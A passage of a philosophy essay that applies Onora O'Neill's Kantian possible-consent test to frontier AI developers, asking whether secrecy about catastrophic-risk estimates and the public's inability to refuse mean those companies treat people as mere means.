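# Secrecy, Opacity and Refusal: O'Neill's Possible-Consent Test Applied to Frontier AI Risk

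## What O'Neill means by possible consent

Onora O'Neill is an Irish philosopher, born in 1941, who has written on Immanuel Kant's ethics since the 1970s. Possible consent is the standard she draws from Kant for deciding when one person wrongs another by using them. Roughly, it is wrong to act on a principle that the people affected could neither agree to nor refuse, whatever answer they would have given. O'Neill developed the standard through cases involving loans, jobs, sexual relationships and famine relief. Companies that build AI systems while accepting some chance of catastrophe would be a much larger and more awkward case, because they affect nearly everyone alive. One careless version of the standard condemns surprise parties, and another excuses a murderer who asks permission first, so the standard needs to be stated carefully before it is applied to these companies.

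O'Neill's test starts from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which he sets out what he takes to be the supreme principle of morality. He words the principle in several ways. In one, known as the Formula of Humanity, he tells his readers to treat the humanity in any person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kleingeld (2020) explains in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that by humanity Kant means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination.

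Kant allows using people as means, provided they are not used merely as means. In his own example, a householder uses a mason to get a house built while the mason uses the householder to get paid. O'Neill (2004) makes the same point with a bank in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, which consists of excerpts from a 1980 essay. A customer who cashes a cheque uses the teller, the teller uses the customer to earn a living, and each consents to their part. O'Neill defines treating someone as a mere means as involving them in a scheme of action to which they could not in principle consent.

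Any such scheme rests on what Kant calls a maxim. O'Neill explains this as the principle on which people see themselves as acting, which is their settled policy if they have one and otherwise whatever principle underlies the particular decision. Someone who decides to give a tenth of this year's income to famine relief has a maxim of tithing for famine relief. The intention that matters is the one the person really acts on, not "some prettified version that one may avow". O'Neill thinks outsiders can often tell the two apart. If a couple practise neither celibacy nor contraception, for example, others need not believe them when they insist that they never meant to have more children. When people's stated intentions ignore the normal and predictable results of what they do, she infers that these are not their true intentions, unless they are amazingly ignorant.

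### The false promise

Kant gives the example of a man short of money whose maxim is to borrow whenever he believes himself in need, and to promise repayment although he knows that he will never repay. Kant writes that the man will see at once that he wants to use the lender merely as a means (*Groundwork* 4:429–30). The lender "cannot possibly" agree to being treated this way, and so cannot share the end of the action.

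That is nearly the whole explanation, and Kleingeld points out how much it leaves open. The problem could be that the lender has not consented, that he could not rationally consent, or that he never had the option of giving or withholding consent because the borrower was deceiving him. It is also unclear what he would have to consent to: the borrower's act, the borrower's maxim, or the use the borrower wants to make of him.

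These readings yield three standards. Actual consent is consent a person has given. Rational consent is consent a person would have sufficient reason to give, or would give if fully rational. Possible consent, O'Neill's standard, requires that people be able to consent to the principle or dissent from it, whether or not they do. The choice of standard affects how people respond to a wrong. They will seek agreement if they think the fault is missing agreement, or argue that the scheme is a good one if they think the fault is bad reasons. For O'Neill, neither response would have righted the borrower's wrong to the lender.

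### Why agreement is not enough, and rational agreement is no better

O'Neill set out her reading in her 1985 article "Between Consenting Adults", where she reached it by ruling out alternatives. A blogger's 2006 summary, also titled *Between Consenting Adults*, records her reasons for rejecting three common ideas of what it takes to treat others as persons. One is that it takes a personal tone and manner. She rejects this because an exchange with a salesperson can be decent but impersonal, while a seducer can be charming and still fail to treat someone as a person.

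Actual consent is a more serious candidate. O'Neill objects that people consent to a proposal under some description of it, and that description may leave out whatever matters morally. The lender agreed to a loan, but the borrower intended something else. Kleingeld reports a related worry of O'Neill's, that manipulation or deceit can produce agreement, and such agreement hardly shows that no one acted wrongly. Kleingeld does not think this defeats the actual-consent standard, since its defenders can restrict it to genuine consent and spell out what that requires. That seems right, but most of the difficulty is then in saying what makes consent genuine, which is largely what O'Neill's own standard is meant to do.

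The rational-consent standard is based on what a fully rational person would agree to. This avoids the problems of ignorance and confusion, because the imagined person has neither. O'Neill rejects the standard because it can lead to coercing actual people in the name of their more rational selves, a danger the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about. She adds that the standard is incomplete unless it specifies which aspects of an action the rational person must agree to.

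Kleingeld retells an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how much a rational-consent standard can permit. Parfit read Kant as holding that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. He imagined someone pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Parfit argued that the man could rationally consent to this, since his death saves a net four lives, and so on Kant's supposed principle the pusher does not use him merely as a means. On this standard, the man's actual refusal would not determine whether the push is wrong. Parfit took the example as a reason to reject the principle, but most Kant scholars, including O'Neill, deny that the principle is Kant's.

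O'Neill sees a shared mistake behind much of this. If morality is fundamentally about giving people what they want, or what they would want if they thought clearly, then asking them is only a way of finding out what that is. According to the summary, she concludes that consent is then "of derivative concern", whereas she wants it to matter for its own sake.

### Dissent that can change something

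In O'Neill's account, an agent uses others when they could not possibly consent to the agent's maxim. She holds that people can consent only if they could also have dissented. People closely affected by a proposal can genuinely dissent, she writes in the 1985 article (p. 259), only if they can "avert or modify the action by withholding consent and collaboration".

So a person who may object, petition and complain while the plan goes ahead unchanged has not had a chance to dissent in O'Neill's sense. On the same page of the article, in a passage quoted by Kahn (2014) in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, she says that whoever made the proposal can respond to dissent by changing it, dropping it, or overriding the dissenters. If he goes ahead anyway, he is enforcing the proposal on them, and O'Neill calls any consent it then receives "spurious".

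Kahn needs this passage because another philosopher, Japa Pallikkathayil, had read possible consent as a weaker requirement, under which one must give people a chance to signal yes or no but need not heed their answer. On that reading, a murderer who asks his victim for permission to shoot, hears a firm no and shoots anyway has complied. Kahn doubts that anyone ever held this view. O'Neill clearly did not, since on her account the murderer would be pressing on in the face of dissent.

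An act can also fail the condition when the person affected agrees to it. Kleingeld describes a dictator who subjects members of an ethnic group she is annihilating to dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a radical utilitarian, sincerely agrees because he believes that the benefit to large numbers of people outweighs his own agony. The dictator laughs with contempt. It would be odd to conclude that she uses all of her subjects except him. Kleingeld uses the case to argue against a simple actual-consent standard and goes on to develop a different theory from O'Neill's, but O'Neill can explain the case too. The man's agreement made no difference, because the dictator would have experimented on him even if he had refused.

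In *The Right to Lie*, Christine Korsgaard (1986), the other main defender of the possible-consent reading, explains that the victim "cannot possibly" assent when something makes assent impossible. It is not enough that the victim does not or would not assent. Her example is a theft in which the stolen object happens to be a gift that the owner had meant for the thief. The owner may be too fond of the thief to feel even annoyed, but the thief has still used the owner as a mere means, because he acted in a way that left the owner no chance to give. It follows that surveys in which most people say they would have agreed to a maxim, or that they dislike it, do not settle whether it passes the test.

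O'Neill did not think anyone could list the conditions that make consent possible in every case. In a passage that Kahn quotes, she says that some conditions may be necessary everywhere and others only in some circumstances, so one has to look at the background. Her example is prostitution, which may outwardly be an agreement between consenting adults. But pimping, brothel keeping, ostracism and the dependence that comes with them may mean that some of these transactions are coerced, though not necessarily by the client.

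### How deception and coercion fail

Deception and coercion are O'Neill's two standard cases of actions that rule out consent. On pages 262–3 of the 1985 article, she explains how each rules it out for a different reason.

In the false promise example, the borrower's maxim is to get money by promising a repayment that he does not intend to make. To carry this out, he has to request a loan, which misleadingly suggests that he has an ordinary borrower's maxim. The lender can and does consent to the ordinary maxim. He cannot consent to the real one, because he does not know of it and the plan works only as long as he does not. He is also misled about the end he is serving. Korsgaard observes that he thinks he is contributing to the borrower's temporary possession of the money, when the borrower wants permanent possession.

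Korsgaard considers a lender who sees through the false promise but still wants the borrower to have the money. He may tell the borrower to forget the nonsense and take the cash, which makes it a handout, or he may hand it over without comment, which means he is only pretending to accept a promise. Either way, he has not accepted a false promise, and the transaction the borrower had in mind has not taken place. The impossibility therefore comes from the borrower's maxim and does not depend on the lender being gullible.

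O'Neill connects this with Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as a law for everyone. In a sentence Kleingeld quotes, she writes that to use another as a mere means is to act on a maxim that the other "cannot also adopt". Someone who makes a false promise to get cash relies on other people not doing the same, because if everybody in need of cash did it, nobody would believe a promise to repay and the method would stop working.

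Coercion does not require secrecy. O'Neill writes that a maxim of coercion may be "brutally plain" and still deny its victims the choice between consent and dissent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* contrasts two cases. In the first, a repairer lies about a refrigerator and tricks its owner into authorising an expensive repair. The owner could refuse the repair but cannot refuse the lie without knowing about it. In the second, a mugger on a dark street points a gun at someone and demands money. The victim knows what is happening but cannot stop it by refusing, since the mugger will get the wallet whether or not the victim hands it over.

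O'Neill's own example of coercion is closer to ordinary business. It comes from "A Simplified Account of Kant's Ethics", a short piece drawn from her writing on famine. A moneylender in an Indian village threatens not to renew a loan that a debtor vitally needs unless the debtor gives him land. The moneylender's maxim is to obtain the land by threatening to withhold something the debtor cannot do without. The debtor must know this, because a threat he had not heard could not move him. He can also agree to the deal. But he cannot escape the moneylender's scheme by refusing, because he would then suffer the threatened loss of the loan and might lose his livelihood with it. He therefore cannot dissent in the way required on page 259, and his signature does not show genuine consent, even though the deal may look like any other on paper.

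The moneylender's threat is arguably coercive because it exploits the debtor's dependence on the loan. He might protest that he has only made an offer, and lenders often decline to renew loans without coercing anyone. O'Neill holds more generally that what look like sales and purchases can be coercive when one party is desperate. Yet she calls it "an immense problem" that coercion and deception are hard to identify in complicated institutional settings. Political and commercial negotiation often contains an element of threat, and she does not claim to know exactly where it becomes coercive.

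The two wrongs work differently, so correcting one may not correct the other. A deceiver can stop deceiving by telling the truth, but the moneylender told the truth from the beginning, and more candour from him would not help the debtor. Conversely, even a genuine right to refuse is of little use to people who do not know what they would be refusing.

One of O'Neill's historical examples falls somewhere between deception and coercion. Her list of unjust practices in European expansion includes the "purchase" of valuable land and resources from people who did not understand commercial transactions, exclusive property or mineral rights, and so did not know that accepting trinkets would destroy their way of life. Some buyers may have said exactly what they wanted, but the sellers had no way of understanding it. If those purchases were also unjust, O'Neill's standard applies to some cases in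 which nobody has said anything false.

### Whose maxim, and which one

O'Neill requires only fundamental maxims to meet the standard. Otherwise it would forbid many things nobody minds, such as a surprise party, which works only if the guest of honour doesn't know about it. On page 266 of the article she says that nobody can make it possible for others to consent to every aspect of a plan, or even every intentional aspect. On page 271 she adds that the jokes and surprises in which friends express their friendship do not count as deceptions, although the same tricks serving another maxim might be fraud, serious disrespect or unacceptable paternalism. The host's fundamental maxim is presumably something like giving a friend pleasure, and the friend can consent to that.

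Kahn notes that this restriction departs from O'Neill's earlier book *Acting on Principle* (1975). He uses it well in replying to Pallikkathayil, who cites self-defence and the state's enforcement of its laws as permissible uses of force. Kahn answers on O'Neill's behalf that the fundamental maxims in such cases are not maxims of force, and adds that some force may be needed to secure the conditions in which people can consent to anything. He concedes that the appeal to fundamental maxims may strike some readers as "somewhat sophistical". The appeal depends heavily on describing the agent's maxim correctly, which is difficult for a person and more difficult for a company, and it may not answer some of the critics' counterexamples.

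O'Neill thinks companies can be judged this way. She says Kantian ethics applies most naturally to individuals but can be extended to agencies with decision-making procedures, including corporations and governments. Their positions do not excuse the people who work in them, because a job adds to the responsibilities a person already has and does not permit using others as mere means.

Korsgaard's version is stricter. Kleingeld explains that O'Neill asks whether others can consent to the maxim, whereas Korsgaard asks whether they can consent to the action. Korsgaard names two conditions of possible assent, "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". An action fails her test if its nature and efficacy depend on another person's ignorance or powerlessness. All lying and all coercion therefore fail, however good the larger purpose. She says the liar treats the other person's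 reason like a machine and looks for the right lever to pull.

Korsgaard applies this even to the case of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. She thinks the Formula of Universal Law would permit lying to him, because he assumes that the householder does not know who he is, so the lie would still work if everyone in the householder's position told it. The Formula of Humanity forbids the lie. But she does not conclude that the householder should give the victim away. She argues that this formula describes an ideal of human relations, and that morality needs special principles for dealing with evil, which may allow or even require what the ideal forbids.

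A maxim that passes O'Neill's test may still be a bad one. She opens *Between consenting adults* (1990), the article as reprinted in *Constructions of Reason*, by saying that making a tool of someone is only one way of failing to treat that person as a person. The test identifies injustice but does not cover beneficence, the duty to support some of other people's ends.

Kleingeld notes, as a criticism, that O'Neill applies the test to anyone an action involves or affects, not only to people the agent sets out to use. Without that breadth, the test would have little relevance to strangers exposed to a risk that someone else chose to take.

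Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, may go ahead while accepting some chance of catastrophe. If they do, could the people exposed to that chance know about it, and about the principle on which the developers accept it? And if those people did know, could they refuse it?

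## The argument that concealment rules out consent

One argument against the developers of frontier AI resembles the case of the false promise, in which the lender did not know the borrower's real plan:

1. People can consent to a risk, or dissent from it, only if they can know about it.
2. Developers withhold their estimates of catastrophic risk and some of their gains in capability, so the people exposed to the risk cannot know about it.
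3. Those people therefore cannot consent to the risk or dissent from it.
4. Anyone who acts on a principle that the people affected could neither consent to nor dissent from treats them as mere means.
5. Developers who withhold this information therefore treat the people they expose as mere means.

Developers differ in how much they withhold. Even if they withhold a great deal, the argument is too easy to resist in this form, because in one sense anyone can know about the risk. For years newspapers have reported warnings that AI could lead to human extinction, some of them from people who run AI companies.

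A stronger version of the argument is more careful about what people need to know. O'Neill's test concerns the maxim, so they need to know what the company takes itself to be doing. If the company believes that its next system has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone and builds it anyway, accepting those odds is part of its maxim. A newspaper reader may have seen other people's estimates, but only someone inside the company can tell him what it believes and what odds it will accept on his behalf.

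Hidden gains in capability matter because outsiders judge the risk largely by what they can see AI systems do. If a company has a far more capable system that it has not announced, outsiders are relying on outdated evidence without knowing it.

O'Neill applies her test only to fundamental maxims, so a developer could keep many details to itself, but a chance of killing everyone is too important to count as a detail. Dougherty's survey *Deception and Consent* describes a proposal for ranking the facts that someone might not know when she agrees to something. A fact is a strong deal-breaker if knowing it would stop her from agreeing in nearly all circumstances, and a weak one if it would do so in only a few. For most people, a 5% chance of dying along with everyone they know would presumably be near the strong end.

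Korsgaard's stricter version of the test suits this argument well because it condemns any action that depends on other people's ignorance. A company would fail it if its project could continue only while the public did not know the odds. The company could not defend itself by replying that most people would have accepted a 5% risk for the sake of new medicines, since what matters to Korsgaard is whether they had the chance to choose.

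Kant also has a publicity test, which Korsgaard discusses. A maxim fails the test if announcing it in advance would defeat the agent's own purpose. A policy of running a 5% risk while keeping the figure secret fails because announcing the policy would reveal the figure.

The argument is also stronger because most people could not work out the odds for themselves. In a doctoral thesis, Wright (2019) argues that Kant's standard of possible universal consent requires consent to be informed as well as uncoerced, and that people cannot give informed consent without access to some kinds of expert knowledge. Few experts outside a company can examine a system it has not released.

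The argument requires only that people can neither accept nor refuse what they cannot find out about. It is therefore compatible with Taylor's view, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy in making a decision.

### Four things to do with a 5% estimate

Failing to tell people about a risk is different from deceiving them about it. In an invented case, a developer's safety team puts the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe at 5%. For simplicity, catastrophe here means the death of everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, so the expected number of deaths is 400 million. The directors believe the figure and approve the project. They then discuss what to tell the public. They could publish the 5% figure, call the risk "low", say nothing, or publish a figure of 0.1%.

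Publishing 0.1% would be a lie. The directors would be asserting a figure they believe to be false, and a reader who trusted them would expect 8 million deaths when the directors themselves expect 400 million. If they had honestly arrived at 0.1% and got it wrong, publishing it would not be a lie. O'Neill (2002) says in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that a passer-by who gives a stranger the wrong directions in good faith is not a deceiver, because deceivers mislead intentionally.

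"Low" is harder to judge. Five per cent is a low chance of rain, but an airline passenger told that the risk of a crash is low does not take it to mean one flight in twenty. Dougherty notes that what a speaker communicates depends on the assumptions that speaker and audience share. If the directors choose the word expecting readers to imagine something far below 5%, they deceive those readers by misleading them, even though they could defend the word in court. If they publish a scale beside it on which "low" covers anything under 10%, readers can see what they mean. If they pick the word without much thought, they may leave readers with a false belief without having deceived them. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns that a proposal may be "economical with the truth", so that people consent to something other than what the proposer will do. Their consent then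 does not make the action legitimate.

If the directors say nothing, they may only be keeping a secret. Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, which leaves out concealment that creates no false belief. He points out that he is concealing his address from his readers without deceiving them. His definition also leaves out omissions that merely allow an existing false belief to persist. By contrast, the philosopher James Edwin Mahon defines deception so that the deceived person either acquires a false belief or continues to have one.

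The difference matters if most of the public already believes the risk is about 0.1% and the directors stay quiet so that people keep believing it. Dougherty's definition does not count this as deception, but Mahon's may, since the directors know the belief is false and intend it to continue. One could doubt, though, whether silence alone makes it continue. It would look much more like deception if the directors also told their staff to steer interviewers away from the subject.

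Publishing the 5% figure deceives nobody, as long as it is the directors' actual estimate. But if the safety team had produced several figures and the directors had released only the smallest, saying that the team "estimated the risk at 5%" could mislead people even though it was true.

### What a promise changes

An earlier promise can turn silence into deception. Suppose a clinic tells a patient that it will phone only if her test result is bad. If the result is bad and the clinic deliberately doesn't phone, she will conclude that she is well, and the clinic will have deceived her about as effectively as if it had sent her a letter giving the all-clear. Similarly, if the developer had published a policy promising to disclose any estimate above 1%, readers who heard nothing would reasonably infer that the estimate was 1% or lower, and the directors would know that readers were inferring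 this. A law requiring disclosure could have a similar effect, at least on people who knew of the law and expected companies to obey it.

A duty to disclose can also make silence wrong even when nobody draws a false conclusion from it. In Dougherty's example, a physician who must disclose a risk factor to her patient must neither deceive the patient about it nor conceal it. Buyers and sellers have more freedom. When Smith wants to lease Jones's car, Smith may play down her interest, and Jones may even mislead Smith about the lowest price Jones would accept, without invalidating their agreement.

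A developer that has promised nothing, in a country with no disclosure law, might say that its position is closer to Jones's than to the physician's. Whether it is depends partly on which of two approaches to consent one takes. Dougherty distinguishes duty-first approaches, which begin with what the person seeking consent owes the other and treat consent as invalid when she fails to provide it, from awareness-first approaches, which begin with what people must be aware of in order to consent. Someone who takes a duty-first approach needs a separate reason to think that developers owe the public their risk estimates, while someone who takes an awareness-first approach can argue that developers owe them because people cannot consent or dissent without them. The argument from concealment needs something like the awareness-first approach, since otherwise it assumes the duty it is supposed to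 establish.

### O'Neill's case against transparency

O'Neill's later work is a serious obstacle to the argument. In *Trust and Transparency*, the fourth of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures on trust, she argued that restoring trust requires us to "reduce deception and lies rather than secrecy". She thought that some secrecy supports deception but some does not. Relatives who trust one another do not disclose all their finances or their love lives, and patients used to tell their doctors things that neither would have repeated outside the consulting room. In such cases secrecy may be part of how people respect one another.

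She also doubted that openness does much to reduce deception. Publishing more information is no sure remedy when someone has deceived others, and it can even make matters worse. People who know that the public will read everything they write may massage the truth. She mentions head teachers and employers who write bland, uninformative references. A safety team that expected its internal memos to appear in the newspapers might similarly write "low" where it would once have written 5%, or stop writing down estimates at all. A rule requiring publication could then leave both the public and the developer with less honest information.

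O'Neill also said that greater transparency can produce a flood of unsorted information and misinformation, which only confuses people unless someone can sort and assess it. If people do not already trust whoever does the sorting, they have little reason to trust the result. In the 2001 article about genetic data, she similarly thought that even people with a high level of scientific training struggle with the way information is now organised, and that providing more of it with more fine print will not solve the problem. A developer could publish hundreds of pages of test results with the 5% in a footnote and leave most readers no better informed.

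A company therefore does not necessarily wrong us by keeping a secret, though its silence may still do harm. For the same reasons, full publication is not the obvious remedy.

O'Neill asks instead that people be able to trace particular claims and undertakings to particular sources and run some checks on whether those sources are truthful and reliable. She says people place and refuse trust well when they can do this. Informed consent can support trust between strangers if the people consenting receive information "whose accuracy they can check and assess for themselves". She admits that this is demanding. Agreement among several sources does not count as checking, since they may have borrowed from one another, as when five newspapers repeat the same company's figure.

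The honest 5% does less well by this standard than one might expect. A member of the public who reads it cannot tell whether the team was competent, what period the figure covers, or whether the directors softened it. To make it checkable, the developer would have to say who made the estimate and on what evidence, answer questions about it, and let someone independent examine the evidence. O'Neill does not expect everyone to do this checking personally. She says people rely on expert advisers, although they must still judge whom to rely on. She wants institutions to account for themselves to others who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. A developer that showed its sensitive evidence to independent assessors and let them publish their own conclusions might meet her demand better than one that published only the number.

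In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill writes that patients, research subjects and tissue donors give genuine consent only if nobody deceives or coerces them and they can judge this for themselves. She recommends giving them a limited amount of accurate, relevant information and easy ways to ask for more. Someone can then choose to stop at the first leaflet because she judges that it tells her enough, and she is not deceived. A public that doesn't know about the 5% and has no way to ask doesn't have that choice.

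### Silence about a lethal risk

O'Neill's examples of innocent secrecy are nearly all about people keeping their own affairs secret. The relatives who don't disclose their love lives are not doing anything to the rest of the family. A man who secretly stores explosives in the cellar of a block of flats may never have lied about it, since none of his neighbours has asked what is there. But his secret is about what he is doing to them, and until they know about it they can neither put up with it nor object. The same is true of a developer that runs a 5% risk of killing everyone and says nothing.

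Other remarks by O'Neill support this. In her 2003 article, she says that everyday transactions, even buying a train ticket, are acceptable only if the parties take part willingly and know how the others' proposed actions will affect them. In her 2001 article, she gives ignorance and deception as separate examples of what makes consent uninformed.

O'Neill nonetheless says that informed consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person consenting. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, accepts her criticism of the usual appeal to autonomy but finds this more modest account of the purpose of informed consent inadequate. The example of the man with the explosives suggests one reason why it might be. Even if the neighbours could be sure that he had never deceived or coerced them, they would still want to know what was in the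 cellar.

A better reply on the developer's behalf is that O'Neill's test applies to the maxim, and "build powerful AI at a 5% risk of catastrophe" can work even if people know about it. A company could announce that maxim and still act on it, whereas the borrower in Kant's example would get no loan if he announced that he didn't intend to repay. So if the developer merely happens to have said nothing, the public may not know its maxim, but the maxim itself does not rule out their consent.

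I think this reply succeeds against some kinds of silence and fails against others, depending on why the developer is silent. If the directors withhold the figure because they expect that publishing it would lead legislators to stop the project or investors to leave, they rely on other people's ignorance, much as the borrower does, and their real maxim includes keeping those people ignorant. If they withhold only technical details that would help someone build a weapon, the project does not depend on anyone's ignorance of the risk. If they would carry on unchanged after publishing the 5%, ignorance makes no difference to whether the project continues, and the complaint against them would have to be that nobody could stop them. The hardest case is probably the developer that never considered telling anyone, because it does not need people to be ignorant but behaves as though their answer would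 not matter.

A developer whose silence is innocent still lacks the public's consent. It may not have used anyone as a mere means by keeping quiet, but it cannot claim that people have accepted the risk, because they have not had the chance to.

### Agreeing to a chatbot

Widespread use of developers' products does not show that users have accepted whatever comes with them, though developers could suggest that it does. O'Neill explains why in her 2003 article. She treats consent as a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping, so a person consents to a proposition describing an action, not to the action under every description of it. Someone can therefore consent to A without consenting to B if they do not see that A entails B, or do not know that A causes B, even if the causal connection is well known to others.

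O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and then objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. She says the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs are made of tissue.

Now suppose that a woman subscribes to a chatbot for help with her tax return, and her subscription helps pay for training a more powerful model that carries the 5% risk. She has agreed that the company may process her questions and charge her card. If she does not know that her money goes towards a new model, or that the model is dangerous, she has not agreed to the danger, although her consent to the chatbot could be perfectly valid. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa 2021) gives this kind of explanation of some deceptions about sex, such as removing a condom without telling one's partner. On its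 account, the partner has given valid consent, but not to the sex act that happened.

Her failure to complain would not help the developer's case either. O'Neill is wary of tacit consent because people who do not protest may not have noticed or understood what is going on, may have adapted to what they are given, or may fear the consequences of dissent. Some of the people exposed to the risk have never used a chatbot, so they do not even have a subscription that could be interpreted as consent.

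However, this line of thought is also a problem for critics of AI companies. If people never consent to consequences they fail to foresee, they consent to very little. As O'Neill writes, "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent". Few airline passengers consent to the effect of their flight on the climate, and it would be strange to infer that every airline uses its passengers as mere means. The possible-consent test does not require that inference, because it depends on whether people could consent or dissent, not on whether they have thought about every consequence. The opacity of consent therefore prevents the developer from defending itself on the grounds that the woman agreed, but it does not show that the developer has wronged her.

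### When nobody knows the odds

The argument so far assumes that the developer has an estimate, such as 5%, to publish or hide. A real developer may have no reliable estimate to withhold. Its staff might offer guesses between 0.5% and 30%, with no agreed method for choosing among them, and it may not know what its next system will be able to do until after training it.

Such a developer need not be a deceiver on the lectures' account of deception. O'Neill says that people who honestly undertake tasks beyond their competence are not deceivers, "irritating as they may be". "Irritating" is too mild a word when the task might kill everyone, but she is surely right that incompetence and deceit are different faults.

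Whether the people exposed could consent is a separate question, because ignorance can be a problem even when nobody has caused it dishonestly. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, recalls Aristotle's example of someone who gives a man a drink to save him and kills him instead. Aristotle counts the act as involuntary because the person did not know what he was doing, whether or not anyone had tricked him. Awareness-first accounts of consent take a similar view. Dougherty explains that, on these accounts, if a false belief is enough to invalidate consent, it does so whether it came from deception, non-disclosure or an innocent mistake. He concedes that many people will find this counterintuitive. The source of the belief may still affect how much blame the other party deserves. A duty-first account would be more favourable to a developer that had honestly told people everything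 it knew, including how limited its knowledge was.

People may still be able to consent to a risk with unknown odds. Volunteers in the first human trial of a new drug do something like this. They can understand that the drug may harm them and that nobody can yet say how likely this is, and they can agree or refuse. The equivalent maxim for a developer would be to build the system even though it cannot tell how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe. People can understand that maxim too, and many would probably find it more alarming than an estimate of 5%. Consent therefore remains possible, at least as far as knowledge is concerned, when a developer honestly says that it does not know the odds.

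For that to hold, the developer's ignorance has to be genuine. If the directors announce that they do not know the risk while withholding staff guesses as high as 30%, their words are true, but readers may take them to mean that there is no particular reason for alarm. The directors would do better to publish the range and explain why they cannot narrow it. They would also have to say that they intend to go ahead anyway, since otherwise people would learn about the uncertainty without learning the maxim. Outsiders can partly check such a statement by comparing it with the internal guesses and with the decisions the directors based on them.

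"We do not know" can also be too vague to consent to. O'Neill warns in the 2003 article that vague and general consent may fail to legitimate an action, and that excessive detail may overwhelm people. In the discussion printed after the article, she accepts generic consent for later research on anonymised data with proper safeguards, partly because specific consent would not be feasible to seek. But she also says that people need different information about a blood sample than about surgery, because the risks differ so much. A developer could name the kinds of catastrophe it has in mind and say that it cannot put odds on them, but it could not name a danger that nobody had thought of. People who accepted "unknown dangers" would not have consented to that one, just as the parents at Alder Hey had not consented to the removal of organs.

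O'Neill deals with incomplete information by letting people change their minds as they learn more. A patient can refuse further chemotherapy, and a research subject can leave a trial. She grants that this has limits, since removing an appendix cannot be undone. People who agreed to an AI project before anyone knew the odds would need a way to withdraw once the odds became clearer. They would need to be able to do so before any catastrophe, because it might leave no survivors.

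## The argument that the public cannot refuse

Suppose a developer has published its 5% estimate, let independent assessors examine the evidence, and announced that it will build the system anyway. People can now understand the maxim as well as the directors do, and they can denounce it in print and protest against it. The developer is no longer concealing anything, but people outside the company are hardly better able to consent, because the directors will carry on building even if the public refuses.

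Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the complaint with a taxi ride. He imagines sitting in the back with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether they should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The driver at least "has the courtesy to ask", whereas Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

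Häggström admits that the cases differ in other ways. The taxi story specifies a probability, but nobody has a reliable one for a new AI model. GPT-5 might also do far more good than saving five minutes, and far more harm than killing four people. He thinks these differences give Altman a stronger obligation than the driver to hold back. A larger benefit would normally be a reason to accept more risk, but here the possible loss also grows, from the people in one car to everyone.

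OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and humanity survived. That doesn't show that asking was unnecessary, just as a safe landing on the far side of the canal wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump. Häggström makes a similar point about the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but when the test went ahead they had only judged it very unlikely.

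The second argument against developers runs as follows:

1. People can genuinely dissent from a plan only if they can avert or modify it by refusing.
2. The people whom frontier AI puts at risk cannot avert or modify developers' plans by refusing, however much they know.
3. They therefore cannot genuinely dissent, and any consent they give is spurious.
4. Anyone who acts on a maxim that rules out genuine dissent by the people affected treats them as mere means.
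5. Developers whose maxim is to build whatever the public answers therefore treat the public as mere means.

The second step is partly a matter of fact, since laws, lawsuits or protests might give people some power to refuse. The last two steps concern the maxim, so they don't follow merely from people having no way to object. A barber does not wrong a customer who is too shy to complain if he would have stopped when asked. Likewise, a developer that would give up its project if it learned that most people opposed it has a better maxim than one that would continue regardless. But a developer that sincerely held that maxim would presumably try to find out what people thought.

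### Threats, force and exposure

It is not obvious that the developers coerce the people they put at risk, because they do not threaten anyone or demand anything from those people. Critics nonetheless sometimes describe the companies' conduct as oppression. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls it "a form of tyranny" to build superintelligence "without the permission or consent of the people".

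O'Neill's moneylender makes a threat because he needs the debtor to hand over the land. A kidnapper who carries a struggling man onto a boat uses force, so he doesn't need the man to do anything. A factory that leaks poison into a village's only source of water uses neither threats nor force. It needs nothing from the villagers and would run just as well if they did not exist, but they cannot leave.

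A developer that runs a 5% risk of killing everyone is most like the factory. This is not coercion in the ordinary sense. *Balancing obligations*, a medical ethics paper on written information for parents facing decisions about life-sustaining treatment, says coercion typically involves force, threats or undue influence designed to lead someone in a weaker position to a particular decision. The factory is not trying to get the villagers to decide anything.

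O'Neill's condition on dissent is broader than this. It requires that people be able to change an action by "withholding consent and collaboration", and it doesn't mention threats or force. Like the debtor, the kidnapped man and the villagers don't meet it.

O'Neill's wording seems to cover exposure that people cannot escape, even though "coercion" is the wrong name for it. Her remark about enforcing a proposal on dissenters fits a factory that keeps leaking after its owners have heard the villagers' complaints. The word "collaboration" causes some difficulty, because the moneylender needs the debtor's collaboration, while the factory needs none from the villagers and so they have none to withhold. This could suggest that her condition applies only to people who have a part in someone's scheme, but it would be strange if bystanders had less protection because the person endangering them didn't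 need their help.

Consent can also matter to exposure. If the taxi passengers had all agreed to the jump, the driver might have been foolish, but he would not have wronged them in the same way. He seems to owe them a duty that they could have released him from. According to *Never Merely as a Means*, an article on O'Neill's account, a lack of consent is relevant to whether someone has used another person merely as a means only if he owed that person such a duty.

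### Refusing the product

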